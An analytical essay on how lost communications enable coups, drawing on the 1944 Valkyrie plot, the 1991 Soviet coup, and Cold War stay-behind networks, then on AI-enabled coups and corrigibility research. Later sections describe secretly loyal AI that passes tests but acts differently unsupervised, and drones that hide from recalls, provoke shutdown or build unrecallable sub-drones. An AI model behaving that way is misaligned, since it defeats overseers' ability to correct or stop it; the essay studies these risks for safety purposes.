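Two other officers, Henning von Tresckow and Claus von Stauffenberg, turned the plan into a coup by drafting extra orders. These announced that Hitler was dead and that "an unscrupulous clique of party leaders" was trying to seize power, so the soldiers carrying them out would believe they were stopping a coup. The orders told the army to occupy transmitters and telephone exchanges, arrest party leaders and senior SS officers, and take over the concentration camps.

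The conspirators thought that success required both Hitler's death and the isolation of his headquarters in East Prussia, according to Blaine Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network. General Erich Fellgiebel, the head of armed forces communications, was responsible for isolating the headquarters. He had warned them that the army, air force, SS and Foreign Office each had their own lines, and that he had to keep the links to the front working. According to Spartacus Educational's *Erich Fellgiebel*, he thought the headquarters could be isolated only for a limited period.

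Stauffenberg left a bomb beside Hitler on 20 July and flew back to Berlin, believing he had killed him. The German Federal Ministry of Defence's *The Bendlerblock* (2017) gives these times:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:42 | The bomb explodes. Hitler survives with minor injuries |
| About 13:00 | A news blackout begins at the headquarters, but the SS lines stay open |
| 15:15 | The conspirators in Berlin hear only that the explosion killed several people, and wait |
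| 15:50–16:00 | Olbricht launches Valkyrie |
| 16:00 | Headquarters sends counter-orders to the military districts |
| 17:00 | Radio stations start reporting that Hitler is alive |
| 17:35 | Teleprinters start sending the message that Hitler is dead |
| 18:30 | Troops cordon off Berlin's government district |
| About 19:00 | Major Otto Ernst Remer, commander of the Berlin guard battalion, speaks to Hitler |

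The conspirators let almost three hours of the blackout pass before they issued an order. Their orders went out at most ten minutes before the counter-orders, but the plan gave units up to six hours to get ready. Fellgiebel couldn't extend the blackout. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Erich Fellgiebel*, he had to restore communications himself once it was clear that Hitler had survived.

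Only Hitler and General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Reserve Army, had authority to start Valkyrie. Fromm telephoned headquarters, learned that Hitler was alive and refused to cooperate. The conspirators arrested him and put his name on an order anyway. Checking the order's source wouldn't have exposed it, because it arrived through the proper channel in the name of an officer entitled to send it.

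Lieutenant Röhrig, who handled the teleprinter messages in Berlin, became suspicious of the orders and delayed them further. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* recounts that most district commands received the conspirators' orders late and alongside opposing ones from Hitler's headquarters.

Remer obeyed at first and sent his battalion to seal off the government district. One of his officers had doubts and asked to check the story with Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Remer then went to see Goebbels himself. Goebbels's telephone still worked, and he put Remer through to Hitler, who ordered him to crush the revolt. Remer had received a medal from Hitler in person the year before and accepted the voice as genuine. That night his soldiers occupied the conspirators' headquarters. Loyal officers had freed Fromm, and he had Stauffenberg, Olbricht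 and two others shot.

A longer blackout would have helped the conspirators, but it might not have been enough. Jander treats Hitler's survival as decisive, since his death would have released soldiers from their personal oath to him and probably won over several undecided generals. Jander also thinks the conspirators relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". Still, in Paris the army disarmed the SS and the Gestapo for several hours even while contradictory messages were arriving. More units would probably have obeyed the conspirators if they had heard nothing from Hitler.

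The conspirators wanted to end a genocidal dictatorship, but people with much worse aims could have used the same method. Safeguards that protect lawful governments from usurpers can also protect a tyrant. A suspicious teleprinter officer and a major who checked his orders would have been admirable in a democracy, but in 1944 they helped to keep Hitler in power.

### Gorbachev's telephone lines, August 1991

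On 18 August 1991 Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. Three officers in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his own kept watch over his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal through which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. At 16:32 their lines went dead. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) contains a translation of the best account of what followed, by the prosecutors who investigated the coup.

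The duty officers could still reach a local exchange by radio telephone, but its operators said they had no contact with anybody and soon stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the conspirators, told the watch commander that communications would be off for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew all about it. The KGB, whose chairman was a leader of the plot, controlled the telephone lines, the guards and the gate.

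Staff in Moscow noticed the break quickly but didn't know its cause. The next morning a duty officer reported that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who was responsible for the president's nuclear link, realised the cut was deliberate only because he had heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow. Boldyrev couldn't reach them until the KGB's deputy chairman allowed the call. The crew erased the terminal's memory and flew out with it that evening.

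Two other briefcases were for Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov, a conspirator, and Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff. Tsypkin, drawing on Valery Yarynich, reports that operators in Moscow deactivated both after Gorbachev's briefcase disappeared. Tsypkin also counts Moiseev as a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction that week stating that this had not been established. There is no evidence that Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the conspirators' figurehead, ever received a briefcase.

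Tsypkin, citing well-informed sources, reports that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed among themselves to block any orders from the conspirators to the nuclear forces. His account fits what Bruce Blair told the Chicago Tribune, that American intelligence had overheard General Yuri Maksimov, head of the rocket forces, ordering his mobile missiles back to their bases. The blog Vukutu reproduces the newspaper's report.

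Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone could still have launched. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole control system. Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the defence industry, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president. Both may have been right if Boldyrev meant the normal procedure and Maslyukov meant a backup.

The backup shows how cutting communications could activate delegated authority. According to Pavel Podvig's description of Soviet nuclear command, the General Staff may use its own codes once it loses contact with the supreme commander. If that arrangement was in place in 1991, the KGB met the condition when it switched off some telephones. There is no sign that anybody meant to use the arrangement, and Perimeter would also have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But Valentin Stepankov, one of the prosecutors, concluded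 that the army's top generals and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces and that the briefcase was nonessential, according to The Moscow Times. The National Security Archive (2021) notes that the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev on 2 September about control of the weapons during Gorbachev's detention, and was not reassured.

The coup failed even though the conspirators kept Gorbachev isolated for three days. On 19 August the army sent tanks into Moscow as ordered. The conspirators then planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Russian president Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The Moscow Times attributes the end of the attack largely to commanders who refused orders.

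The evidence for open refusal is weaker than that suggests. Generals who attended the planning meeting testified that nobody there refused his task. But the head of the air force and the commander of the airborne troops privately promised Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack, and Yazov called off the advance after hearing how large the crowds were. The generals were willing to drive tanks through the city but did not want to fire on people, and Yazov had to allow for that reluctance before he gave the final order.

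### Replacing the people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did that work, a very small group, or even one person, could manage without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

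- **Open loyalty.** A political or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone in charge of an AI project makes its systems secretly loyal to them. Military robots might pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons development or cyberattacks.

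Davidson discussed the paper that August in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan (2025) that begins with how people stage coups without AI. That is a sensible place to start because the argument depends on how much human refusal protects governments now. Suppose a coup needs 20 battalion commanders and each is 90 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12 percent. If 20 automated battalions run the same program, which is 90 percent likely to obey, the chance is still 90 percent. Real commanders are less independent because they watch one another, and plotters rarely need every unit. But a few reluctant generals made a difference in 1991, and a force running identical programs would have no such minority.

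A leader with a loyal automated force can order it to act, so he doesn't need to cut communications to start a coup. Preloaded orders matter more once the coup has begun. The 1991 Soviet coup ended when Yazov changed his mind and withdrew his troops. An automated force with standing instructions could continue after its leader had been arrested or had given up, and if it was also out of contact, nobody could tell it to stop. A weapon with secret loyalties may also behave well under supervision but differently without it, so testers need to examine both conditions.

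A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out, in response to *AI-Enabled Coups*, that a usurper would have to trust the AI. Someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep it in check, so a system with goals of its own could take the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful usurper but not a reckless one, and it makes the result of a reckless attempt worse.

The paper may also underrate how much protection automation could provide. Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and if the training worked, every copy would refuse. The paper recommends rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. But a system can refuse an unlawful order only if it can recognise one. The Valkyrie plotters presented their orders as a defence of the state against a coup. A law-abiding program in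 Remer's position could have been deceived as he was, and without a communications link it could not have contacted anyone to check the orders.

The scenario also requires much more automation than armies have today. Nearly all of Ukraine's drones still need a pilot, and a drone that hunts supply trucks can't guard a radio station or hold a minister in custody. The paper counters that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces did not intervene, so a usurper might need to automate only a small part of the army.

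### Would plotters cut links they need?

A coup needs constant communication, so a general blackout would also hurt the people who caused it. The conspirators against Hitler in 1944 sent their orders by teleprinter, and Stauffenberg spent the evening telephoning commanders. But people who run a network can cut parts of it. In 1991 the KGB cut off communications at Foros, where Gorbachev was staying, and kept its own telephones working. Preloaded orders also reduce the need to communicate.

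Plotters might also expect somebody to notice the isolation, but noticing helps only if the news reaches someone willing and able to act on it. Boldyrev's centre registered the broken link within about half an hour. Some 15 hours passed before he understood the cause, and he then obeyed the order to remove the president's terminal.

A better reason for doubt is that few weapons in service gain authority when they lose contact. Most drones return, land or continue their existing mission. People are more often given wider authority when contact is lost, as under Eisenhower's instructions or Iran's mosaic defence. In wartime, Iran's regional commands could hardly have told an insider's sabotage from bomb damage, though nothing suggests that an insider cut their links.

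Activation is therefore a small risk with today's weapons. Shielding is a more realistic risk, because thousands of drones can now finish an attack without a link. An officer could use it to wreck a ceasefire in an afternoon, but drones that fly for a few hours would not keep anyone in power for long. That would change if armies gave automated units orders lasting months.

### Silence must not enlarge authority

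The most useful safeguard is a rule that, after losing contact, a unit may do only what it was already allowed to do while in contact. Insiders then cannot activate new authority by cutting communications. They could still cut communications to shield the unit's existing authority from being revoked, so that authority also needs an end date.

Reducing machines' authority when they lose contact can also help a plotter. If the machines guarding a parliament are set to stand down, a plotter can remove the guard by cutting their link. A government can limit this danger by having people guard its institutions, and by not relying on a single type of machine whose units would all stop at once.

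Nuclear states break the rule deliberately when they want to be able to retaliate after losing their leaders. A British submarine commander, for example, opens the prime minister's letter because nobody answers. States that make this exception should require evidence that insiders can't produce just by cutting communications. Perimeter reportedly requires evidence of nuclear explosions, which meets this standard much better than Eisenhower's Atlantic instructions did.

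Orders should also bind their recipients to an office, not a person. German soldiers had sworn an oath to Hitler himself, so the conspirators against him thought they had to kill him before the army would follow anyone else. But an office can have rival claimants. Under Soviet succession rules, Tsypkin explains, a backup briefcase would have gone to Yanaev if Gorbachev had died or left office. Yanaev and his fellow plotters were telling the country that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, and a rule applied mechanically would have let them benefit from that lie. A body outside the plotters' control, such as a court or parliament, has to confirm that the office has a new holder.

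News of a leader's isolation should travel by independent paths. Suppose there are three reporting paths, and plotters have a 10 percent chance of controlling any one of them. The chance that they control all three is 1 in 1,000 if a separate organisation runs each path, but still 1 in 10 if one organisation runs them all. At Foros the KGB controlled almost everything. Yeltsin broke up the KGB afterwards, but according to Tsypkin, by 2004 the service that guarded Russia's leaders also ran their communications. It answered directly to the president, which protects him from a rival agency but not from the service itself.

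Finally, advance authority should expire when the government's term ends, unless the new government renews it. An outgoing leader then can't leave behind a force that obeys old instructions indefinitely. A leader who refuses to leave might still try to renew the authority, so renewal should also require the consent of someone the leader can't dismiss. These rules don't stop a coup in the first year of a five-year term, when a standing order could have four years left. Governments therefore need much shorter limits on the orders that would be most useful for seizing power.

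## What happened to political oversight of the Cold War stay-behind networks?

An order can outlast the government that gave it if officials stop telling new ministers that it exists. This happened with several stay-behind networks, the secret groups that Western European governments prepared during the Cold War to resist a Soviet occupation. When the public learned about the networks in late 1990, some were almost 40 years old, and ministers responsible for them knew little or nothing about them. Governments closed most of the networks within weeks. Critics accuse members of the Italian network of taking part in terrorism, but the available evidence doesn't establish that they did.

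### A resistance prepared in advance

Norway's defence minister, Jens Christian Hauge, had led military resistance to the German occupation, and inexperience and improvisation had hampered that resistance. From 1948, Norway therefore prepared a network in peacetime, and other countries did the same. Volunteers would lead ordinary lives until an invasion and stay where they were as the front passed. Time's *NATO's Secret Armies* describes how they would then gather intelligence, open escape routes and form resistance movements. They had radios, and some also had caches of weapons and explosives.

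Cornu (1991), a Swiss investigating magistrate, compared the networks for his government in *Relations entre l'organisation P-26 et des organisations analogues à l'étranger*. The Swiss network's chief told him that any such organisation needed command, communications, intelligence, propaganda, logistics and sabotage. Each Swiss member knew only a superior and a few others, so a captured member could betray very few people.

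The planners expected their governments to be out of reach. Belgium's justice minister said in 1990 that the network was meant to let the government move somewhere safe and stay in contact with people at home. The Swiss prepared a headquarters in exile in Britain and later considered Ireland. This was pre-delegation on a large scale, because members received their mission, training and equipment years before anyone could know what an exiled government would want.

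Two international committees coordinated the networks of several NATO countries. In November 1990, a NATO spokesman denied that the alliance had anything to do with them, and the next day another said the denial was wrong. Cornu found informal links between the committees and NATO, but no sign that NATO gave them orders.

### Three networks compared

| | Italy (Gladio) | Switzerland (P-26) | Belgium |
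|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1951–52 | 1957, reorganised from 1979 to 1981 | 1951 |
| Members | About 600 | About 400 | About 120 |
| Who knew | Military intelligence and some political leaders | The army's top officers, defence ministers in outline, a few members of parliament | The civilian and military intelligence services |
| Who could activate it | Presumably military intelligence, which ran it | "On order", with no rule on whose order. A few insiders could do it alone | Presumably a government in exile |
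| Who dissolved it | The government, in late 1990 | The government, on 14 November 1990 | The government, in late 1990 |

Norton-Taylor (1990) reported in The Guardian that a magistrate investigating a neo-fascist attack had discovered the Gladio network by chance. Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti then confirmed to parliament that it existed. Italian intelligence had given some politicians an information note about the network, but this was much weaker than a rule requiring that every new government be told.

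In 1948, Belgium's prime minister and justice minister allowed the security service to discuss a stay-behind network with its allies. Wilfried Martens, prime minister for most of the 11 years before the disclosure, said in 1990 that he had never heard of the network. A Senate commission took evidence, and in 1991 Belgium created a standing committee to oversee its intelligence services.

The networks' own managers had begun to doubt that they were still needed. Representatives of the national services met in Brussels on 23 and 24 October 1990 to discuss the networks' future now that relations with the East had changed. According to a magazine report that Cornu cites, the German representative wanted to dissolve the committee in 1991. The networks might have ended soon anyway, though the Soviet threat had been fading for some time before anyone closed them.

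### Who held the key to P-26?

The Swiss case is the best documented. A parliamentary commission, the CEP DMF, published its findings in *Evénements survenus au DMF* (1990) and examined with particular care who could start or stop the network.

The chief of the General Staff founded P-26 with a document of September 1981, in which he instructed the organisation to activate resistance "on order" but didn't specify who would give the order. The commission concluded that in peacetime the power probably lay with the chief of the General Staff. It could not work out what would happen once the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, appointed a wartime head of the resistance.

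The commission found that a few trusted people could activate the organisation without the government or the General Staff, so the missing rule hardly mattered in practice. P-26's chief admitted that the Federal Council had no control over starting or stopping the organisation, and said the safeguard was the character of the people in charge. Since autumn 1989 he and his colleagues had been taking steps to deny themselves access to the operational equipment, so they had noticed the problem before parliament did.

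The defence ministry replied that P-26 was only a training organisation. Turning it into a fighting force would take a long time and several stages, and only the political authorities could order the resistance to begin. The commission instead judged P-26 by what it could do. P-26 was capable of serious sabotage with the roughly 300 members who had finished their training and an arsenal that Année politique suisse's *Dissolution de la P-26 et du P-27* puts at several hundred firearms, plus grenades and explosives.

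The conditions for using P-26 were also loose. Its chief's plan of April 1982 listed four situations:

1. A foreign army crosses Swiss territory on its way elsewhere.
2. A foreign army invades in order to conquer the country.
3. An enemy occupies Switzerland. The mandate continues even if the occupier divides the country up.
4. A political upheaval takes place through blackmail, subversion "or comparable activities".

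An officer can see an invasion happening, but identifying subversion requires a judgement about why a government fell. If a left-wing coalition had won an election with Soviet money behind it, P-26's leaders would have had to decide whether the voters or Moscow had brought it to power. The commission objected that no resistance organisation should make that decision, and the Federal Council agreed. However, the plan said such an upheaval would aim to occupy the whole country, so its author may have had only a disguised invasion in mind.

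Ordinary members of P-26 could do little to correct a bad order. They knew only one superior and could not check whether an order came from someone entitled to give it. The organization's chief testified that it banned violence against Swiss citizens, but the commission found no such ban in the documents. The commission objected that only the members' good intentions kept them from plotting, though it didn't suspect them of doing so.

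An order to stand down might also have failed. A Federal Council directive from the Second World War told the Swiss to disbelieve any announcement that their government had surrendered, much the same rule that the Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda followed on Lubang. In the late 1970s, when Swiss officials were planning for resistance under occupation, the foreign ministry objected that such a rule meant giving up, in advance, the government's power to capitulate. A former member of the defence staff told the commission that this objection prevailed, and it isn't clear that the directive ever bound P-26.

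### How the networks outlasted their ministers

Swiss officials treated vague or silent approval as permission. A paragraph in a 1973 government report stated that occupation could not mean the end of all resistance. Parliament barely discussed the paragraph and didn't know that preparations were already under way, but military leaders treated the paragraph as their legal basis from then on. In September 1979 the chief of the General Staff, Hans Senn, described the resistance organisation to the Federal Council in two pages of a 17-page presentation. Nobody commented, and Senn took the silence as a "green light". He reasoned that ministers wanted to be able to deny involvement and would have objected if they disagreed.

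A scandal over Swiss espionage in Austria then led to a reorganisation, and P-26 replaced the older network. The new chief dismissed the older network as "theatre scenery" but took over its installations, some of its instructors and about 150 of its members. Neither the defence minister nor the Federal Council received the 1981 founding document, and none of the ministers the commission questioned knew the chief's real name.

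The defence ministers knew that P-26 existed, but they knew much less about its close cooperation with British intelligence, which trained its leaders and kept some of its planned parachute drop zones on file. Of the four ministers Cornu describes, Georges-André Chevallaz had heard of short courses in England, and the other three knew nothing of the cooperation. One of the three, Jean-Pascal Delamuraz, had earlier chaired the parliamentary group that examined the previous network and judged its new status acceptable in a democracy. According to the commission, that group had not looked into the legal basis or parliamentary control.

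A minister who doesn't know about a network can't close it, so its managers don't have to persuade that minister to keep it. Suppose that each minister who knows has a 20 percent chance of shutting it down. The network has about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten ministers if all of them know, and about a 60 percent chance if only one in four knows.

Even a minister who knew about a network could lose control of it. In 1981 Chevallaz and the chief of the General Staff at the time blocked a project to direct the resistance from exile in Britain. The government admitted in its *Rapport sur la nature des liens éventuels entre l'organisation P-26* (Conseil fédéral, 1991) that the next chief of staff ignored the decision and did not tell the defence minister. Planning continued for a radio centre in Britain. No jamming or forgery was involved, as the countermand had reached the right office.

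Spending records gave ministers and parliaments little help in finding the networks. The Swiss network cost about a million francs a year in 1979, too little to stand out in a defence budget. Officials from the federal audit office checked P-26's accounts, but the receipts were shredded after each quarterly audit. Between 1983 and 1986, P-26's managers also destroyed nearly all their older papers on foreign contacts. In other countries, the CIA at first paid for many of the units, according to Time. That money would not have appeared in the budgets those countries' parliaments voted on.

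None of the three networks seems to have had a mandate with an expiry date. If each government had needed to renew the mandate, as with the leases described earlier, someone would have had to explain the network to Martens in his first weeks in office.

Secrecy had a legitimate purpose. An occupier would interrogate ministers and seize their files, so a minister who knew members' names could have got them killed. But a minister doesn't need names to decide whether a network should exist, what should activate it and how to stop it. The Federal Council likewise concluded in 1991 that secrecy towards outsiders was compatible with consulting the political authorities before important decisions.

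A former Swiss defence minister made a better case for P-26 itself. He told the commission that without an official resistance, private bands would form in disorder after an invasion, and the state would have even less control over them. In the parliamentary debate that November, one speaker called the commission's approach somewhat legalistic and defended resistance to occupation as legitimate (Swiss Parliament, 1990). The commission had never disputed that such resistance was legitimate, but it doubted that P-26 could have commanded other groups once the government that gave it authority had gone silent or was acting against it under duress.

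### Did members take part in terrorism?

Bombings killed many Italians between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Courts have convicted neo-fascists of several of these attacks, and intelligence officers of obstructing investigations. Gladio was exposed by the investigation into a car bomb that killed three policemen at Peteano in 1972. The neo-fascist Vincenzo Vinciguerra is serving a life sentence for that attack. Some accounts trace the explosive to a Gladio arms cache, but Vinciguerra's conviction doesn't establish where the explosive came from or that Gladio's leaders knew of the plan.

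The Swiss historian Daniele Ganser has made the best-known argument for a wider connection. Ganser (2006), in *The ghost of Machiavelli*, starts from an Italian military intelligence document about Gladio dated 1 June 1959. In *The Puzzling Story of NATO's Secret Armies During the Cold War*, his summary for the history website HNN, he reads the document as giving the networks a "dual purpose" of preparing for a Soviet invasion and for an emergency at home even if no invasion came. In his view, the networks became a tool against the left, and terrorism blamed on the left helped keep communists out of government.

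The claim about a domestic purpose has some independent support. Cornu concluded that in some countries, whose names the censors removed, the network would probably have acted if communists had taken power. He thought this unlikely in Belgium. A 1990 newspaper article, reprinted in Statewatch's *Operation Gladio* (1991), dates an American network in northern Italy to 1947 and describes it as intended for use if communists staged an uprising or won an election.

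However, a plan to resist a communist government is not evidence of a bombing campaign to prevent one. In *The Italian ‘Stay-Behind’ network*, the Italian historian Nuti (2007) studied the documents given to Italy's parliamentary inquiries and concluded that they do not justify assuming that Gladio was involved in illegal acts connected with the terrorism of those years. Olav Riste, who worked on the Norwegian network's history, complained in a review of Ganser's 2005 book that Ganser had distorted Riste's research and accepted many unfounded allegations as fact.

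Libero Gualtieri, who chaired the Italian parliament's commission on terrorism, took a much harsher view than Nuti. His draft report, quoted in Statewatch's *Italian report on Gladio*, called Gladio an illegal armed band and part of a strategy that used tension to justify "stabilising interventions". The report deserves some weight because he had access to the evidence, but it was a politician's draft rather than a court judgment, and calling an organisation illegal is different from saying that its members planted bombs.

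Nuti's conclusion is also limited, because it rests on the documents that the inquiries received. An intelligence service is unlikely to have filed a record of helping terrorists, and the Swiss purge shows how easily such organisations could empty their own archives. But the missing records can't supply the evidence that Ganser's argument lacks. On present evidence, it is reasonable to believe that some networks were prepared to play a domestic political role if needed, and that individual members or suppliers may have had contact with extremists. There is no good evidence that the networks as organisations ran a terrorist campaign.

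Belgium has a similar dispute over the Brabant killings, a series of attacks between 1982 and 1985. Some publications link a neo-Nazi group to both the killings and the stay-behind network. No court has convicted anyone of the killings, so the link rests on conjecture about who the killers were.

Secrecy keeps these suspicions alive. A researcher who studied Sweden's network writes in Aspects of History's *A Spy in the Archive* that other researchers, believing there were few sources, largely left the subject to journalists and conspiracy theorists. When Switzerland released a censored version of Cornu's report in 2018, 27 folders and dossiers from his inquiry had gone missing. Cornu told Swiss radio that he didn't think the missing files would reveal any major omission, according to Swissinfo's *Details of secret Cold War Swiss army finally revealed*. The full report stays closed until 2041,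 and he expected people to call even that version a fake.

### The European Parliament's demands

On 22 November 1990, about a month after Andreotti's statement, the European Parliament adopted its *Resolution on the Gladio affair*. The resolution condemned the networks, called on governments to dismantle them, and asked national courts and parliaments to investigate. It also protested that American officers at NATO's military headquarters had encouraged the networks.

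The resolution does not prove the terrorism allegation, though it is sometimes cited as proof. It refers to judicial inquiries as evidence that military secret services, "or uncontrolled branches thereof", were involved in terrorism in certain countries, but that passage is about secret services, not the networks. The members had no findings of their own on whether the networks had links with terrorist groups, and they asked for an investigation. Their complaint about oversight was better founded. They objected that the networks had their own arsenals and answered to no parliament, and that people in the highest offices were often not told about them, which the Swiss and Belgian cases support.

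### Would hidden machines be easier to control?

A government could now prepare for occupation by hiding machines instead of recruiting people. It might bury armed drones near bridges, or leave uncrewed submarines on the seabed outside its harbours. Some of what went wrong with the stay-behind networks would happen again, because officials could keep the machines secret from ministers, as they did with P-26's British contacts.

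People are harder to keep secret than machines. P-26 recruited only from the age of 45, and more than a quarter of its leadership was over 60, so it constantly needed replacements. The federal police vetted candidates, so more people knew about the organization. If each of 400 members had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of talking, the chance of nobody talking for ten years would be about 2 percent. P-26 lasted roughly nine years, so its members were probably more discreet than that, but the risk grew with every recruit. A buried drone can't talk carelessly or come to doubt its orders, but it also can't testify at an inquiry.

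A hidden machine needs power. A 100-watt-hour battery, about the size of a large laptop's, could in principle run a one-milliwatt timer and receiver for 11 years. If the machine also ran a one-watt camera to watch for an invasion, the battery would last about four days. A machine hidden for years would therefore have to sleep until a signal woke it or get power from outside. Batteries also age, seals leak and explosives deteriorate, so somebody has to visit. Each visit needs a technician and a budget, which an auditor could find.

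Some weapons remain dangerous when neglected, though. *CIA Organized Secret Army in Western Europe*, a news report from November 1990, cites a former Dutch defence minister as saying that people had come across some of his country's hidden arms dumps during the previous decade. Somebody still has to pick up and use the weapons in a forgotten dump, but a forgotten machine with a working battery might not need anyone to operate it.

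A loose trigger such as "subversion" would cause a different problem, because it is at least as hard to program as hostile intent. An engineer would have to use a stand-in, such as the loss of a government signal, or leave the decision to a person with a transmitter. A change of government that interrupted the signal could set off the machines. If a person held the transmitter, control would again depend on that person's character, but there would no longer be hundreds of members who might refuse to act.

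Closing the networks was fairly simple because the countries were at peace. Members could read in a newspaper that their government had dissolved their organisation, and they had jobs and families to go back to. A buried machine has to receive a valid shutdown order, or somebody has to dig it up. Digging up every machine requires a complete list of locations, and the Swiss predecessor of P-26 never had a complete list of its own members, because recruits could bring in further recruits. If officials destroyed the list of locations, as P-26's managers destroyed their files, a minister could abolish the programme without knowing where the machines were.

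## Is a weapon out of contact an instance of the corrigibility problem?

A drone buried in a valley stays armed if its shutdown order never arrives or if it ignores the order. Corrigibility concerns the second failure. A system is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by its legitimate overseers and doesn't try to prevent either. The drone would obey a recall if one got through, so losing contact doesn't make it incorrigible, and the same is true of most weapons now in service. The two problems merge when the weapon is controlled by an AI agent capable enough to interpret its orders and affect whether anyone can reach it.

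### Why would a machine resist shutdown?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea to AI research. They call a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least reports the damage.
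4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A machine that chooses whatever best serves a goal has a reason to violate all four. It can usually achieve more of its goal while it is running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. It also has a reason to resist a change of goal, because it judges the change by its current goal. It may understand that its programmers meant something else and still have no reason to let them fix the mistake.

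Soares and colleagues simplified the problem by studying a machine with a single shutdown button. They wanted the machine to shut down when somebody presses the button and to have no reason to prevent or cause the press. Any machines it builds should also obey shutdown commands. While nobody has pressed the button, it should do its normal job.

The obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down on command, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose a drone's software scores 10 points for finishing its mission and estimates a 30 percent chance of a recall. It can fly behind a ridge where no recall can reach it, using fuel that lowers its score by 1 point. It can also lose 1 point by behaving so alarmingly that headquarters is certain to recall it.

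| Points for stopping when recalled | Stay in contact | Hide behind the ridge | Provoke a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |

The drone hides if it gets no reward for stopping, and provokes a recall if the reward is 20. Soares and colleagues warn that a machine in the second case might do deliberate harm to get its button pressed. Any reward between about 6.7 and 11.4 removes both incentives. That range narrows towards 10 as hiding and provoking a recall get easier. The value of finishing the mission also changes during the flight.

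### The balancing proposal and its failures

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a reward that adjusts itself. The idea comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a person who watches an AI system and keeps a finger on a detonator. The system would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, unless it was indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

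Let *U*ₙ be the machine's score for its normal job and *U*ₛ its score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the machine receives *U*ₛ plus a correction:

*f* = E[*U*ₙ | no press] − E[*U*ₛ | press]

The first term adds the utility the machine would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so the expected total is the same either way. Soares and colleagues prove that the machine shuts down on command and won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

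However, they also prove that until somebody presses the button, the machine acts as if nobody ever will, so it makes no effort to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. Their example is a machine that writes control software for heavy construction equipment and won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the equipment stop on command. A large drone designed this way could launch smaller ones without recall receivers, because each receiver adds weight and doesn't help the mission.

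The machine can also arrange for its own shutdown button to be pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the machine the same 10 after a press. Building the arm therefore raises its expected score from 5 to 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin. In a more serious setting, the machine might arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

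No proposal in the paper by Soares and colleagues met all the requirements. They add that it is hard even to define a safe shutdown for a machine halfway through constructing a building. The same difficulty arises with an armed drone over a town.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the effect of making a machine unsure of what people want. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to approve the plan or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to benefit the human, but it doesn't know whether its plan would.

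Suppose an attack is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, perhaps because a ceasefire has started. Attacking at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A well-informed human would allow the good attacks and stop the bad ones, so asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The human's knowledge adds 4, so the machine has a reason to leave its off switch working.

In general, the gain from asking a rational, well-informed human is the smaller of the expected benefit from good attacks (here 9) and the expected harm from bad ones (here 4). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative and is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good attack and a bad one.

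A machine that reasons like this would also accept some loss to stay in contact. If flying back to a place with a signal reduces the value of asking from 9 to 8, asking is still better than attacking, which is worth 5.

But once jamming makes contact impossible, the extra 4 is no longer available. The machine can only attack for 5 or stop for 0, so a pure maximiser attacks.

| Chance that the attack does harm | Attack at once | Ask first | Best choice without a link |
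|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 9.5 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | Attack |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8 | Either |
| 0.3 | −5 | 7 | Stop |

The machine itself has to estimate the probability in the first column. If peace talks have raised the actual chance of harm to 0.3 but the machine still estimates 0.1, it attacks, and the expected loss is 5.

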